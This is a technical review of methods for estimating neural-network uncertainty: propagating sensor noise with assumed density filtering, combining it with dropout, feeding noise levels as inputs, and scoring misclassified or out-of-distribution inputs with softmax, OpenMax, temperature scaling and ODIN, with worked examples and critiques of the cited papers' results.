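Kendall and Gal's networks had to learn the noise level from training examples. For a camera or other sensor, the noise level is often available in advance from the data sheet or calibration. Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, propose a method for robots that uses this information. The method calculates how much variance the sensor noise causes in the network's output, and repeats the calculation with different random units switched off to include model uncertainty. It also works on networks that are already trained.

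### Assumed density filtering

In an ordinary network, each unit's output, called its activation, is a single number. Assumed density filtering (ADF) replaces that number with a mean and a variance. The technique comes from models of systems that change over time. *Streaming Variational Inference for Bayesian Nonparametric Mixture Models* (2014) explains that ADF repeatedly replaces a distribution that is too complicated to compute with the closest member of a simpler family. Gast and Roth (2018) adapted it to image networks in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, using normal distributions as the simpler family and treating each unit as independent of the others in its layer.

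The calculation starts with the sensor reading as the mean and the sensor's noise as the variance. Suppose the inputs to a linear layer have means μⱼ and variances vⱼ. A unit with weights wⱼ and bias b then has

mean = Σ wⱼμⱼ + b

variance = Σ wⱼ²vⱼ

Most networks follow this with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the number going in has mean μ and variance v = s², the number coming out has

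mean m = μ Φ(μ/s) + s φ(μ/s)

variance = (μ² + v) Φ(μ/s) + μs φ(μ/s) − m²

φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. Gast and Roth print μ instead of μ² in the variance; *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) gives the correct form. The method approximates each layer's result as normal before passing it to the next layer, and repeats this up to the output.

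For example, suppose a unit has weights 3 and −4, no bias, and two inputs with means of 4 and 3, each with a variance of 0.04. The mean of the weighted sum is 12 − 12 = 0, and its variance is 9 × 0.04 + 16 × 0.04 = 1. After the ReLU, the mean is 0.40 and the variance is 0.34. An ordinary network given only the mean inputs would output 0, but the correct average is 0.40, because noise makes the sum positive half the time and the ReLU sets negative sums to 0. *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (2018) illustrates the same effect with a trained image network, whose average output for noisy copies of an image differs from its output for the clean image.

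Gast and Roth left out model uncertainty, citing Kendall and Gal's argument that it matters less than noise in many vision tasks. They tested ADF on optical flow, which means estimating how each pixel moves between two video frames. Their ADF network processed 38 frames per second, compared with 106 for the ordinary network and 3 for a dropout network that used 30 runs per estimate. It also had a better average log-likelihood than the dropout network on film-like test scenes, −3.9 against −7.1. They trained the ADF network with means and variances from the start, whereas Loquercio and colleagues convert a network that is already trained.

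### Adding dropout

The combined method has three steps:

1. Replace each layer with its ADF version, keeping the trained weights.
2. Run this network T times with dropout on, using the same reading and noise level. Run t returns a mean mₜ and a variance vₜ.
3. Take the average of the means, m̄, as the prediction and calculate the total variance.

The formula for the last step is

total variance = (1/T) Σ [vₜ + (mₜ − m̄)²]

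The average of vₜ measures the uncertainty from the sensor noise, and the spread of the means measures the uncertainty from the weights. Loquercio and colleagues used 20 runs, which allowed about ten predictions per second on their steering task.

Kendall and Gal's total has the same form, with a learned variance in place of vₜ. Loquercio and colleagues object that Kendall and Gal treat data and model uncertainty as completely independent. This objection seems too strong, because Kendall and Gal also average the variance over runs with different weights. *Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Russell and Reale, 2019) explicitly assumes independence and still uses a total of this form, extended to cover correlations between outputs. Loquercio and colleagues' method is new in that the variance comes from a stated noise level and the noise also affects the means.

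For a network trained without dropout, they try 20 dropout rates and keep the one with the best log-likelihood on labelled data. Their justification assumes that the labels are almost free of noise. If the labels are ambiguous, a higher dropout rate may score better only because it widens the total variance enough to cover the resulting errors. The variance attributed to the weights could then include uncertainty that comes from the labels.

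### Why the two sources don't simply add

For example, a network might compute y = wx, where the weight w is 1 or 3 with equal probability and the input x has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.04. The output has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.04 if w is 1, and a mean of 3 and a variance of 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 if w is 3. The total output variance is 1.2, which is the sum of the average propagated variance (0.2) and the variance of the two means (1).

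A simpler calculation uses only the average weight, 2, to propagate the input noise, which gives 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. Adding the 1 from the weights gives 1.16. The missing 0.04 is the variance of the weight times the variance of the input. It arises because a weight above the average increases the noise variance more than a weight equally far below the average reduces it.

This interaction would disappear if the sensor were perfect or the weight were known, so it can't be uniquely assigned to one source. Loquercio and colleagues' formula puts it in the input part. Fixing the input, calculating the variance across weights, and then averaging over inputs puts it in the weight part instead.

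| Calculation | Input part | Weight part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagate noise for each weight, then average | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Vary the weight for each input, then average | 0.16 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Use only the average weight and average input | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.16 |

The interaction is often small. If the weight were 1.9 or 2.1, it would be 0.0004, compared with 0.16 from the input noise.

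Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, use the calculation in the last row for networks with random inputs and weights. They describe their linear approximation as exact as long as no unit switches between the two slopes of its activation function. That is true if only the input varies, but not when the weights vary too, because y = wx has no such switch and the approximation still misses the 0.04. *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation* (2026) instead writes the covariance of each layer as an input term, a weight term and a further term. An exact formula needs a third term when inputs and weights both vary.

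Loquercio and colleagues also argue that a very noisy input should have high model uncertainty, even if it is of a familiar kind. In their method, noise can affect the spread of the means but doesn't always increase it. In y = wx, that spread is 1 at any noise level. Suppose instead that a ReLU unit receives x + b, where the reading of x is 0 and the uncertain bias b is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Without noise, the outputs are 0 and 1, and their variance is 0.25. With noise of standard deviation 1, the means are 0.40 and 1.08, and their variance falls to 0.12. The total variance still rises, from 0.25 to 0.66, because it includes the propagated noise.

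How the interaction is assigned affects the conclusions of *Unified Uncertainties* (Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich, 2024). The paper's formula varies the weights for each input, as in the middle row of the table. They trained classifiers on two interlocking half-moons of points with noise of standard deviation 0.1, then tested them with standard deviations of up to 1.0. When they propagated the noise with a linear approximation, the epistemic estimate rose and the input estimate hardly changed. When they ran the network on noisy copies of each point, the input estimate rose, but the boundary between the classes became ragged.

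They conclude that input noise becomes epistemic uncertainty as it passes through a network. But more training data would not make a sensor more precise, so the linear method seems to have assigned the noise to the wrong source. They say the method's main drawback is that it fails to predict the rise in input uncertainty.

A different interaction arises when a network's predictions become its next inputs, as in weather forecasting. If we start with x = 1 exactly and apply y = wx twice with the same unknown weight, the result is 1 or 9, with a variance of 16. Treating the intermediate result as independent of the weight gives a variance of only 9. Adams and Venturi found a similar problem with a network that simulates a chaotic system of 200 variables. Ignoring the covariance between the state and the weights substantially underestimated the variance, but storing it took about 48 gigabytes,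 and a forecast of 500 steps took 13 hours. They based the uncertainty in the weights on fluctuations late in training and scaled it up to make it noticeable, so their experiments test the propagation but not the estimate of model uncertainty.

### Vision and control experiments

Loquercio and colleagues compared their method with dropout alone, ADF alone, and Kendall and Gal's combination of dropout and learned variance. The first task was to predict a car's steering angle from camera images, using a dataset of about 70,000. The second was to predict how an object in a video would move by the next frame. For both tasks, they assumed input noise with a variance of 2, in units of pixel brightness. The third task was to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes.

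They judged the uncertainty estimates by negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower when the predicted variances better match the actual errors. The steering error is a root-mean-square error, and the motion error is the average distance between predicted and true motion.

| Method | Steering error | Steering NLL | Motion error | Motion NLL | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
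| Dropout | 0.09 | −0.72 | 5.99 | 6.96 | 93.2 | 4.79 |
| ADF | 0.10 | −0.89 | 6.12 | 5.74 | 93.7 | 15.2 |
| Dropout and learned variance | 0.11 | −1.1 | 6.79 | 5.28 | – | – |
| ADF and dropout | 0.09 | −1.0 | 5.91 | 4.07 | 94.0 | 2.65 |

The improvement of "up to 23% in accuracy" in the abstract is the fall in NLL on motion prediction, from 5.28 to 4.07, which concerns the quality of the uncertainty estimate. The motion error was only about 1 per cent lower than with dropout alone. A percentage is also a poor way to compare NLL scores, because they have no natural zero. Measuring motion in different units could add 1 to both scores, and the same difference would then be 19 per cent. On steering, the learned variance had a slightly better NLL than the combined method but a larger prediction error.

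The CIFAR-10 scores are averages of a "per-class" NLL, which is probably not the usual cross-entropy loss. If it were, a uniform guess over the ten classes would score 2.30 and beat all three methods. Loquercio and colleagues left the learned variance out of this comparison because it failed to converge and, they say, its training is designed for regression, but Kendall and Gal had also proposed a version for classification.

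These results suggest that including both sources of uncertainty helps. They don't show that modeling the interaction helps, because no baseline computed the two parts separately and added them. The tables also give no variation between training runs. Some of the gain may come from the choice of dropout rate. Loquercio and colleagues chose theirs after training to get a good log-likelihood, whereas the baselines had to be retrained and used the rate from training.

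In the control experiment, a small network corrected a physical model of a simulated drone for effects such as air drag. The drone ignored the correction whenever the total uncertainty exceeded five times its average on held-out data. On a circular path, the tracking error was 0.271 with the physical model alone, 0.086 with the network's corrections and 0.084 when the uncertainty check was added. On a figure of eight, the errors were 0.299, 0.255 and 0.234. Adding the check therefore reduced the error by 2 per cent on the circle and 8 per cent on the figure of eight, but without a comparison to dropout or ADF alone, we can't tell whether the combined estimate was necessary.

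### Normal distributions and independent units

After a ReLU, a unit's distribution is no longer normal, because the ReLU sets all negative values to zero. ADF calculates the correct mean and variance for one ReLU with a normal input, but Thompson and McCrory point out that the inputs to later layers are only approximately normal. They derive exact formulas for the output mean and variance of a network with one hidden layer, including the correlations between its units. They checked the formulas on a network that estimates battery health. The difference between the formulas' results and a simulation's shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as expected if the formulas are exact.

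A common remedy for deeper networks is to use more flexible distributions. Monchot, Coquelin and colleagues (2023), in *Input uncertainty propagation through trained neural networks*, propagate a mixture of normal distributions, which can have more than one peak. Their algorithm splits a component when a measure of the approximation error is too high, and they prove that the estimated output distribution converges. *Piecewise Linear Transformation* avoids the assumption because a ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of its input space. Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, calculate guaranteed bounds on the probability that the output is below any given value. These bounds converge to the true probability as the resolution increases.

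Independence between units is a more serious assumption. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input with a variance of 0.04. Their sum has a variance of 0.16 and their difference has a variance of 0, since the copies are always equal. ADF gives 0.08 for both because it treats the copies as independent. Real networks contain many units that respond to the same pixels, so such errors can build up from layer to layer.

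In *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024) replace the network with a linear approximation around the sensor reading. The output covariance is then JΣJᵀ, where J contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the inputs and Σ is the covariance of the input noise. This keeps the correlations without storing a covariance for every layer. They tested the method on small networks with four ReLU layers, trained to classify flowers, and used a million simulated inputs to estimate the true output distribution. They scored the method by its overlap with that distribution, where 1 is a perfect match.

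| Method | Overlap, noise 0.1 | Overlap, noise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line approximation with correlations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Straight-line approximation without correlations | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Matching means and variances without correlations, as in ADF | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Running the network on 100 noisy copies | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Both methods without correlations did far worse than running the network on 100 noisy copies. How they treat a single ReLU made little difference by comparison. The straight-line approximation can get the mean and variance of a ReLU's output wrong. For the unit in the earlier example, it gives 0 and 1 instead of 0.40 and 0.34, and if the input mean were slightly negative, it would give a variance of 0. However, Petersen and colleagues prove that no other normal distribution overlaps more with the true output of a single ReLU than the one this approximation gives.

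On a larger image network, the differences in the class probabilities were much smaller. With noise of 0.01, the distance from the true probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0007 with correlations and 0.021 for the ADF approach. With noise of 0.1, they were 0.037 and 0.044. However, a pass through the training data took 251 seconds with correlations, compared with 31 for the ADF approach and 10 for the ordinary network.

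Petersen and colleagues add that matching means and variances leads to poor predictions in networks trained without it, because the means drift from the values the network was trained to produce. Loquercio and colleagues' converted networks still predicted about as accurately as their baselines, perhaps because the noise they assumed was low, which may have kept the drift small. When Petersen and colleagues added their propagated variance to a learned output variance, the combination gave the narrowest prediction intervals on five of eight regression datasets, which suggests that the two variances can complement each other.

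Other researchers have worked on keeping the correlations. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) gives formulas for passing a full covariance through the activation functions. *Uncertainty Propagation through Trained Deep Neural Networks Using Factor Graphs* (2023) treats propagation as an optimisation problem to handle connections that skip layers. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, found that a linear approximation stayed accurate even for large input noise, in networks whose units keep a small slope for negative values. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) calculates the effect of activation functions exactly for normally distributed inputs. With random weights, though, even this method is approximate after one hidden layer, because the product of a random weight and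 a random input is not normally distributed.

### A known noise level

Loquercio and colleagues tested what happens when the assumed noise level is wrong. They added noise of known variance to the steering images but always set the variance assumed by their method to 0.01. The scores are log-likelihoods, so higher is better.

| Method | Actual variance 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
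| ADF | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Dropout and learned variance | 0.99 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| ADF and dropout | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

They conclude that their method handles increasing noise better than the baselines. That is true at 0.1, but at 0.05 both dropout and ADF alone did better. They also say performance peaks when the stated noise is correct. The experiment can't establish this, because the images got worse as the stated value became less accurate, and every method's score fell. A better test would keep the images the same and vary only the stated noise.

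Even with the correct noise level, ADF can misrepresent what is known about the true input, because it centres its distribution on the reading and ignores that some true values may be much more common than others. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a sensor with a noise variance of 1 reads 4. The most plausible true value is then 2, with a variance of 0.5, but ADF would start from a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. ADF also assumes that noise is normal and independent from pixel to pixel, which poorly describes motion blur or a dirty lens.

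Loquercio and colleagues apply the noise level to a network trained without it. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, in the experiments described next, instead supply it as an extra input during training so that the network can learn to use it.

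## Networks that are told how noisy their inputs are

Wright noted in *Neural network regression with input uncertainty* (1998) and *Bayesian approach to neural-network modeling with input uncertainty* (1999) that Bayesian neural networks generally assumed exact inputs, and offered two remedies. The first, for small and symmetric noise, adds a term that depends on the noise variance to the usual error bar. The second treats the true input as a hidden variable and samples it together with the weights, using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples from a posterior through a long series of random steps. *Neural network modelling with input uncertainty* (Cornford, Wright and colleagues, 2000) tried this on a noisy sine wave and on satellite radar data for estimating winds at the sea surface.

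The hidden variable is useful because noisy training inputs distort what a network learns. Suppose the true relationship is y = 2x, the true inputs have a standard deviation of 1, and the sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise spreads the data out horizontally but not vertically, so the best-fitting line has a slope of only 1. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, gives the general formula. The slope shrinks by a factor of

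1 / (1 + σ²/s²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and s that of the true inputs. The number of examples doesn't appear in the formula, so more data of the same quality won't help. Ting found that the predictions of a network with over 4,000 weights shrank by the same factor as a straight-line fit.

Ting's remedy is similar to Wright's, but it looks for a single best value of each true input instead of sampling many. Training adjusts these values along with the weights, and penalises both errors in the answer and the distance between each value and its reading. When the noise was as large as the spread of the inputs, this restored the full slope. With three inputs that all depended on one underlying quantity, it raised the slope from about 20 to about 70 per cent of the correct value. The user has to supply the noise level. When Martin and Elster tried to learn it from the data,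 the estimated noise level often shrank to zero, so they fixed the ratio of input noise to output noise in advance.

In the example above, the flattened slope of 1 predicts better than the true slope of 2 when a new reading has the same noise, with a mean squared error of 2 instead of 4. This is because an extreme reading is probably extreme partly by chance. For an exact reading, the true slope is better. If some readings are noisier than others, no single slope is best for all of them, and a network could do better if it received the noise level of each reading.

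### A second input for the noise level

In *The information of attribute uncertainties*, Rodrigues, Abramo and Hirata (2021) designed a network of this kind to distinguish curves that bend upwards from curves that bend downwards, using 20 noisy measurements of each curve. Each measurement had its own noise level, which the network received in a second channel alongside the measurement.

Knowing the noise level helps because more precise measurements should get more weight. Suppose two measurements of the same quantity are 10 and 12, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. The plain average is 11, but weighting each by one over its variance gives 10.02. The networks with a noise channel came close to the accuracy of a least-squares fit weighted this way. A network without the channel was less accurate at every training set size tested.

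The channel is useless if every measurement has the same noise level, because its value never changes. It also made no difference with Poisson noise, the kind found in counts of random events, because the noise level is roughly the square root of the count and the measurement already contains that information.

Rodrigues and colleagues also used MCMC to calculate the probability that each classification was right and compared it with the network's confidence. When the noise levels were nearly equal, the mean squared difference was 0.0059 without the noise channel and 0.0052 with it. When they varied widely, it was 0.0386 without the channel and 0.0087 with it.

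Before making this comparison, they had to convert the confidences with a fitted curve, because the network was about 94 per cent confident where MCMC gave 80 per cent. The network may not have been overconfident, because the MCMC calculation treated all curvatures between −3 and 3 as equally likely, while the real ones clustered around 1 and −1. A network can learn this clustering from its training examples, and it justifies more confidence.

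### Adding a noise channel to Bayesian networks

Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich adopted the two-input design and asked whether Bayesian networks and their usual substitutes can use it. In their network for two-dimensional points, one layer of ten units processes the two coordinates and another processes the two noise values. The network then joins the results and passes them through two layers of 20 units, the only Bayesian layers. For images, they used an 18-layer network with separate first layers for the two inputs and made only its last block Bayesian.

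They compared an ordinary network with Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of five networks, DropConnect, DUQ and Flipout. DropConnect switches off random weights instead of random units. DUQ bases its confidence on the distance between an input's features and the nearest class centre. *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation needed to train networks with random weights.

In the Bayesian version of such a network, each weight has a normal distribution, and training adjusts its mean and standard deviation by variational inference. Drawing new weights for every example takes a lot of computation, so programs usually draw one set for each batch of training examples. The randomness of that shared draw doesn't average out over the batch. Flipout also draws one set of deviations from the means, but it flips their signs at random for each example. If the shared deviation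 for a weight is 0.3, some examples use the mean plus 0.3 and others the mean minus 0.3. This works if the deviations are independent and symmetric around zero. Wen and colleagues found that Flipout reduced the randomness of the gradient about as well as separate draws, with roughly twice the computation of a shared draw. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich call the whole Bayesian network trained this way "Flipout".

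Their first test used Two Moons, the half-moons of points from the previous section. They trained with a noise level of 0.2 and tested with levels from 0 to 2. As the level rose, confidence fell clearly only for the ensemble and Flipout. It fell slightly for the other uncertainty methods, while the ordinary network became badly calibrated. The second test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They trained with a noise level of 0.1 and tested with levels up to 0.3, and confidence again fell clearly only for the ensemble and Flipout.

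Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich also trained networks on Two Moons with several noise levels. Even with five levels in the training data, the confidence of most methods hardly changed with the noise level. They conclude that these networks had learned to ignore the noise channel.

The third test was to fit the curve y = x sin x with added noise. Dropout and DropConnect gave large uncertainties that didn't vary with the noise level. The ensemble's uncertainty rose with the noise level, while with Flipout, mostly the average prediction changed.

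It is hard to say how well Flipout did overall, because the paper's descriptions of the results disagree.

| Part of the paper | Methods described as responding to the noise channel |
|---|---|
| Abstract | Ensembles and Flipout |
| List of contributions | Only ensembles, to some extent |
| Two Moons with several training levels, main text | Only Flipout |
| Two Moons with several training levels, caption | Mainly ensembles |
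| Curve fitting, main text | Ensembles and Flipout |
| Curve fitting, first caption | Ensembles and dropout most |
| Curve fitting, second caption | Ensembles most, Flipout barely |
| Conclusions | Ensembles and, to a lesser extent, Flipout |

Flipout also had the lowest test accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, at 85.9 per cent, compared with 87.7 to 88.7 for the others. The evidence that ensembles respond to the channel is more consistent, but it isn't clear that they respond for the right reason.

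### Was ignoring the channel a mistake?

Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich write that they put "the original data point" into the first channel and fill the second with random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If they did exactly this, the first channel had no added noise and the second didn't contain a standard deviation. About half of the second channel's values would be negative, which a standard deviation can't be.

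Random draws carry some information about σ. A Fashion-MNIST picture has 784 pixels, and 784 draws are enough to estimate σ to within about 3 per cent. A Two Moons point has only two coordinates, and with two draws the best possible rule for telling a σ of 0.2 from a σ of 0.4 would be right only about 74 per cent of the time.

But σ would be irrelevant anyway. If the first channel is clean and the second is random, the second doesn't affect the right answer, so the best possible network ignores it. The networks trained on several noise levels would then have learned the right thing, and a fall in confidence would be an error.

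Other parts of the paper suggest a different procedure. Its sample pictures show noise added to the Two Moons points and the clothing images, and its conclusions describe the second input as the standard deviation of the added noise. The same researchers added noise to the training points in their 2024 paper with de Jong. The description of the set-up is also unreliable on another detail, since it gives the training noise for Two Moons as 0.5, while the results give it as 0.2. The paper names the software library that supplied the Bayesian layers but doesn't link to code for the experiments, which could have shown which procedure was used.

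The calibration results are a weak clue. On Fashion-MNIST, the ensemble's confidence fell but its calibration error changed little, so its accuracy probably fell too. Noisy images would explain the drop in accuracy, but so would strange values in the second channel that disrupted the predictions. The paper doesn't break down accuracy by noise level.

If the readings were noisy and the second channel held the true noise level, ignoring it was a real failure. Suppose the boundary between two classes is at 0, a sensor reads 0.5, and all true values are equally likely beforehand. The probability that the true value is above 0 is 0.99 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, 0.69 if it is 1, and 0.60 if it is 2. A network that used the channel properly would lower its confidence as the noise increased.

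Even then, training at a single noise level couldn't have taught the networks to do this. Suppose a network computes the score wx + vσ + b, and σ is 0.2 for every training example. Training determines only the sum 0.2v + b, so v can have any value if b compensates. Two members of an ensemble with v = 1 and v = −1 could agree exactly at σ = 0.2, but their scores would then differ by 3.6 at σ = 2. The ensemble's confidence would fall because σ = 2 was unfamiliar, even though neither member had learned that noisy readings are less reliable. The same could happen with random draws, since a σ of 2 produces much larger values than a σ of 0.2.

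This may explain why the ensemble did so well in the first two tests. It also fits the result with several training levels, if the first channel was clean. When σ varies, every member has to learn how the channel relates to the answer. If there is no relation, the members all learn a v near zero and no longer disagree, even at levels above those in the training data.

Separately, the curve-fitting test's formula adds noise to y, whereas the question was about noise in x. The test's uncertainty estimate is only the spread of predictions across ensemble members or repeated runs. If every member had learned exactly how input noise affects the answer, they would all agree and the estimate would be zero. A rising spread therefore can't show that an ensemble has learned to model input noise.

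### A better test

A better experiment would add noise to the readings themselves, vary its standard deviation from one training example to the next, and put that standard deviation in the second channel. It would then compare the network's confidence with the correct probability. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues argued in 2024 that such checks are difficult because there are no true values for uncertainty. That is a fair point about photographs, but for Two Moons one can calculate them. If the clean training points are c₁, c₂ and so on, and the noise is normal, the probability that a reading x comes from the first class is

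p(class 1 | x, σ) = Σ₁ exp(−‖x − cⱼ‖² / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−‖x − cⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where Σ₁ runs over the points in the first class and Σ over all of them. The size of a drop in confidence would then no longer be the measure of success, since a network can also become too uncertain.

Tests should also vary the stated noise and the actual noise separately. If only the stated level goes up and the reading stays the same, confidence near the boundary should fall by the amount the formula gives. If the actual noise goes up but the stated level doesn't, calibration should get worse because the network isn't told about the change. A network that ignores the stated noise level would fail the first check. One that only reacts to unfamiliar values would change its confidence by the wrong amount, even at noise levels inside the training range.

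For ensembles and Flipout, splitting the uncertainty into its aleatoric and epistemic parts would also help, but Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich leave this to future work. Known sensor noise should make each member less certain while the members still agree. If most of the extra uncertainty comes from disagreement, the ensemble is probably reacting to an unfamiliar number in the second channel.

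## Scores from outputs, pre-softmax values and perturbed inputs

The methods described so far model noise in the input, uncertainty about the weights, or both. Self-evaluation scores model neither and need only one trained network. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, made such scores easy to compare by defining two tasks and a very simple baseline score.

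### The softmax baseline

The first task, error detection, is to separate the test examples a network gets wrong from those it gets right. The second, out-of-distribution detection, is to separate inputs of a new kind from inputs like the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the second term. Their baseline for both tasks is the largest softmax probability. The table shows how well it detected errors on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs from 10 or 100 classes.

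| Dataset | Test error (%) | AUROC for errors | Average confidence when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69 | 0.97 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96 | 0.93 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7 | 0.87 | 66 |

The confidence values are badly misleading, but their ranking is useful. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to the digit classifier, its average confidence was 91 per cent. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 0.90, because the classifier was even more confident on most real digits.

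A score with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 5 per cent of predictions are wrong, and a threshold flags 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 predictions, it flags 40 wrong and 95 correct, so only about 30 per cent of the flags are justified. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of flags that are justified. For detecting errors on CIFAR-10, this area was 0.43, compared with 0.05 for random guessing.

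The baseline also did well at detecting unfamiliar inputs, as long as they were very different from the training data. The AUROC was 0.95 for a CIFAR-10 network shown photographs of scenes. For a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, it was 0.80 on tweets and 0.61 on blog posts, which are closer to newspaper prose.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also showed that a network's features can contain information about unfamiliar inputs that the softmax output lacks. They added a part that reconstructs the input from the features and trained a small detector on clean and distorted examples. On speech recordings with background noise or in another language, the average AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.97. The detector was trained with only artificial noise, so it generalized to kinds of input that were not in its training data.

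### Distance from typical class scores

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, and they must add up to 1 over the known classes even if the input belongs to none of them. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, proposed a replacement called OpenMax that adds an "unknown" class. It uses the whole pattern of class scores. A photograph of a hammerhead shark, for instance, normally also produces fairly high scores for other sharks and for whales. The method works as follows:

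1. For each class, average the class scores over the training examples that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of these examples is from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, which is suited to extreme values, to the largest distances.
3. For a new input, use the fitted distributions to estimate the probability that it is an outlier for each of its highest-scoring classes.
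4. Reduce the scores of these classes according to the outlier probabilities, and give the total amount removed to the unknown class.
5. Apply the softmax to the enlarged list. Reject the input if the unknown class wins or if the top probability is below a threshold.

Suppose the classes are hammerhead, great white shark and baseball, and hammerheads typically score (10, 7, 0). The softmax gives such an image a probability of 0.95. An artificial image with scores of (10, 0, 0) gets 0.9999, although its pattern is unlike that of a real hammerhead. If OpenMax is certain that it is an outlier and removes 90 per cent of the top score, the hammerhead score falls to 1 and the unknown class gets 9. The unknown class then has a probability of over 0.999. (The formula printed in the paper has the outlier probability the wrong way round and would reduce the scores of typical images most.)

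Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on an ImageNet classifier with 50,000 ordinary images, 15,000 images from classes absent from its training data, and 15,000 "fooling" images that other researchers had generated to make a network give high-confidence predictions. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than a softmax with the best threshold, a gain of about 4 percentage points, and 9,847 more than a network that never rejects an image. Almost a fifth of the test images were designed to fool a softmax network.

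OpenMax is less useful for unfamiliar classes that closely resemble known ones, such as another species of shark, because the network gives both similar patterns of scores. It also rejected some ordinary images that the network had misclassified, especially images with several objects. *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) reports better results with a method that models the class scores directly, without the averages or distances.

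### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, described above as a remedy for overconfidence, divides every class score by a temperature T before the softmax. With scores of (10, 5, 0), the top probability is 0.993 at T = 1, 0.506 at T = 10 and 0.335 at T = 1,000, almost the one third of a uniform guess. For calibration, practitioners usually choose the T that minimises the cross-entropy loss on held-out labelled examples.

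The predicted class stays the same at every temperature. With two classes, the ranking of inputs by top probability also stays the same. With three or more, the ranking can change, contrary to the claim in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) that it stays the same. The table compares a familiar image of a dog with an unfamiliar image that the network also labels "dog".

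| Scores for dog, cat and truck | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image (10, 5, 0) | 0.993 | 0.506 |
| Unfamiliar image (10, 4, 4) | 0.995 | 0.477 |

At T = 1, the probability depends mostly on the closest competing class, and the familiar image gets a slightly lower probability because dogs resemble cats. At a high temperature, the probability depends on the average lead over the other classes, which is 7.5 for the familiar image and 6 for the unfamiliar one. A high temperature can therefore improve the detection of unfamiliar images, even though it makes the probabilities useless as measures of confidence.

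Another way to use all the class probabilities is to compute their entropy. In *Useful Confidence Measures*, Yona, Feder and Laish (2022) point out that when the top probability is 0.9, the remaining 0.1 can belong to one other class or be spread over nine. The entropy is 0.33 nats in the first case and 0.54 in the second, if the spread is even. They tested confidence measures on product reviews by people who weren't in the training data. For a standard language model, the calibration error was 10.7 per cent with the top probability and 2.7 per cent with an entropy-based measure.

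Entropy and the top probability can be about equally good at picking out errors. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of a ten-class image classifier, the two scores ranked the test images almost identically, and their AUROCs for errors differed only in the third decimal place.

### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, combined a high temperature with a small change to the input. They called the method ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks". It has four steps:

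1. Run the network on the image x, divide the class scores by T and apply the softmax. Let S(x; T) be the top probability.
2. Compute the gradient of log S with respect to the pixels. It gives, for each pixel, how fast the log-probability of the predicted class would rise if the pixel became brighter.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises this probability.
4. Run the network on the altered image with the same T, and call the original image out-of-distribution if the new top probability is at or below a threshold δ.

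The altered image is

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

where "sign" is +1 for a positive gradient and −1 for a negative one. This is the reverse of a well-known method for fooling networks, which nudges the pixels to lower the probability of the right class. ODIN uses the altered image only to judge familiarity, and the class prediction still comes from the original image. The gradient is also different from the ones in the next section, which are gradients with respect to the weights.

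For a small ε, the nudge raises log S by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all pixels. Suppose two images each have a top probability of 0.50, with sums of 100 and 50. With ε = 0.0014, their probabilities rise to about 0.58 and 0.54. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images usually have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones with the same softmax score, so the nudge widens the gap between the two groups' scores.

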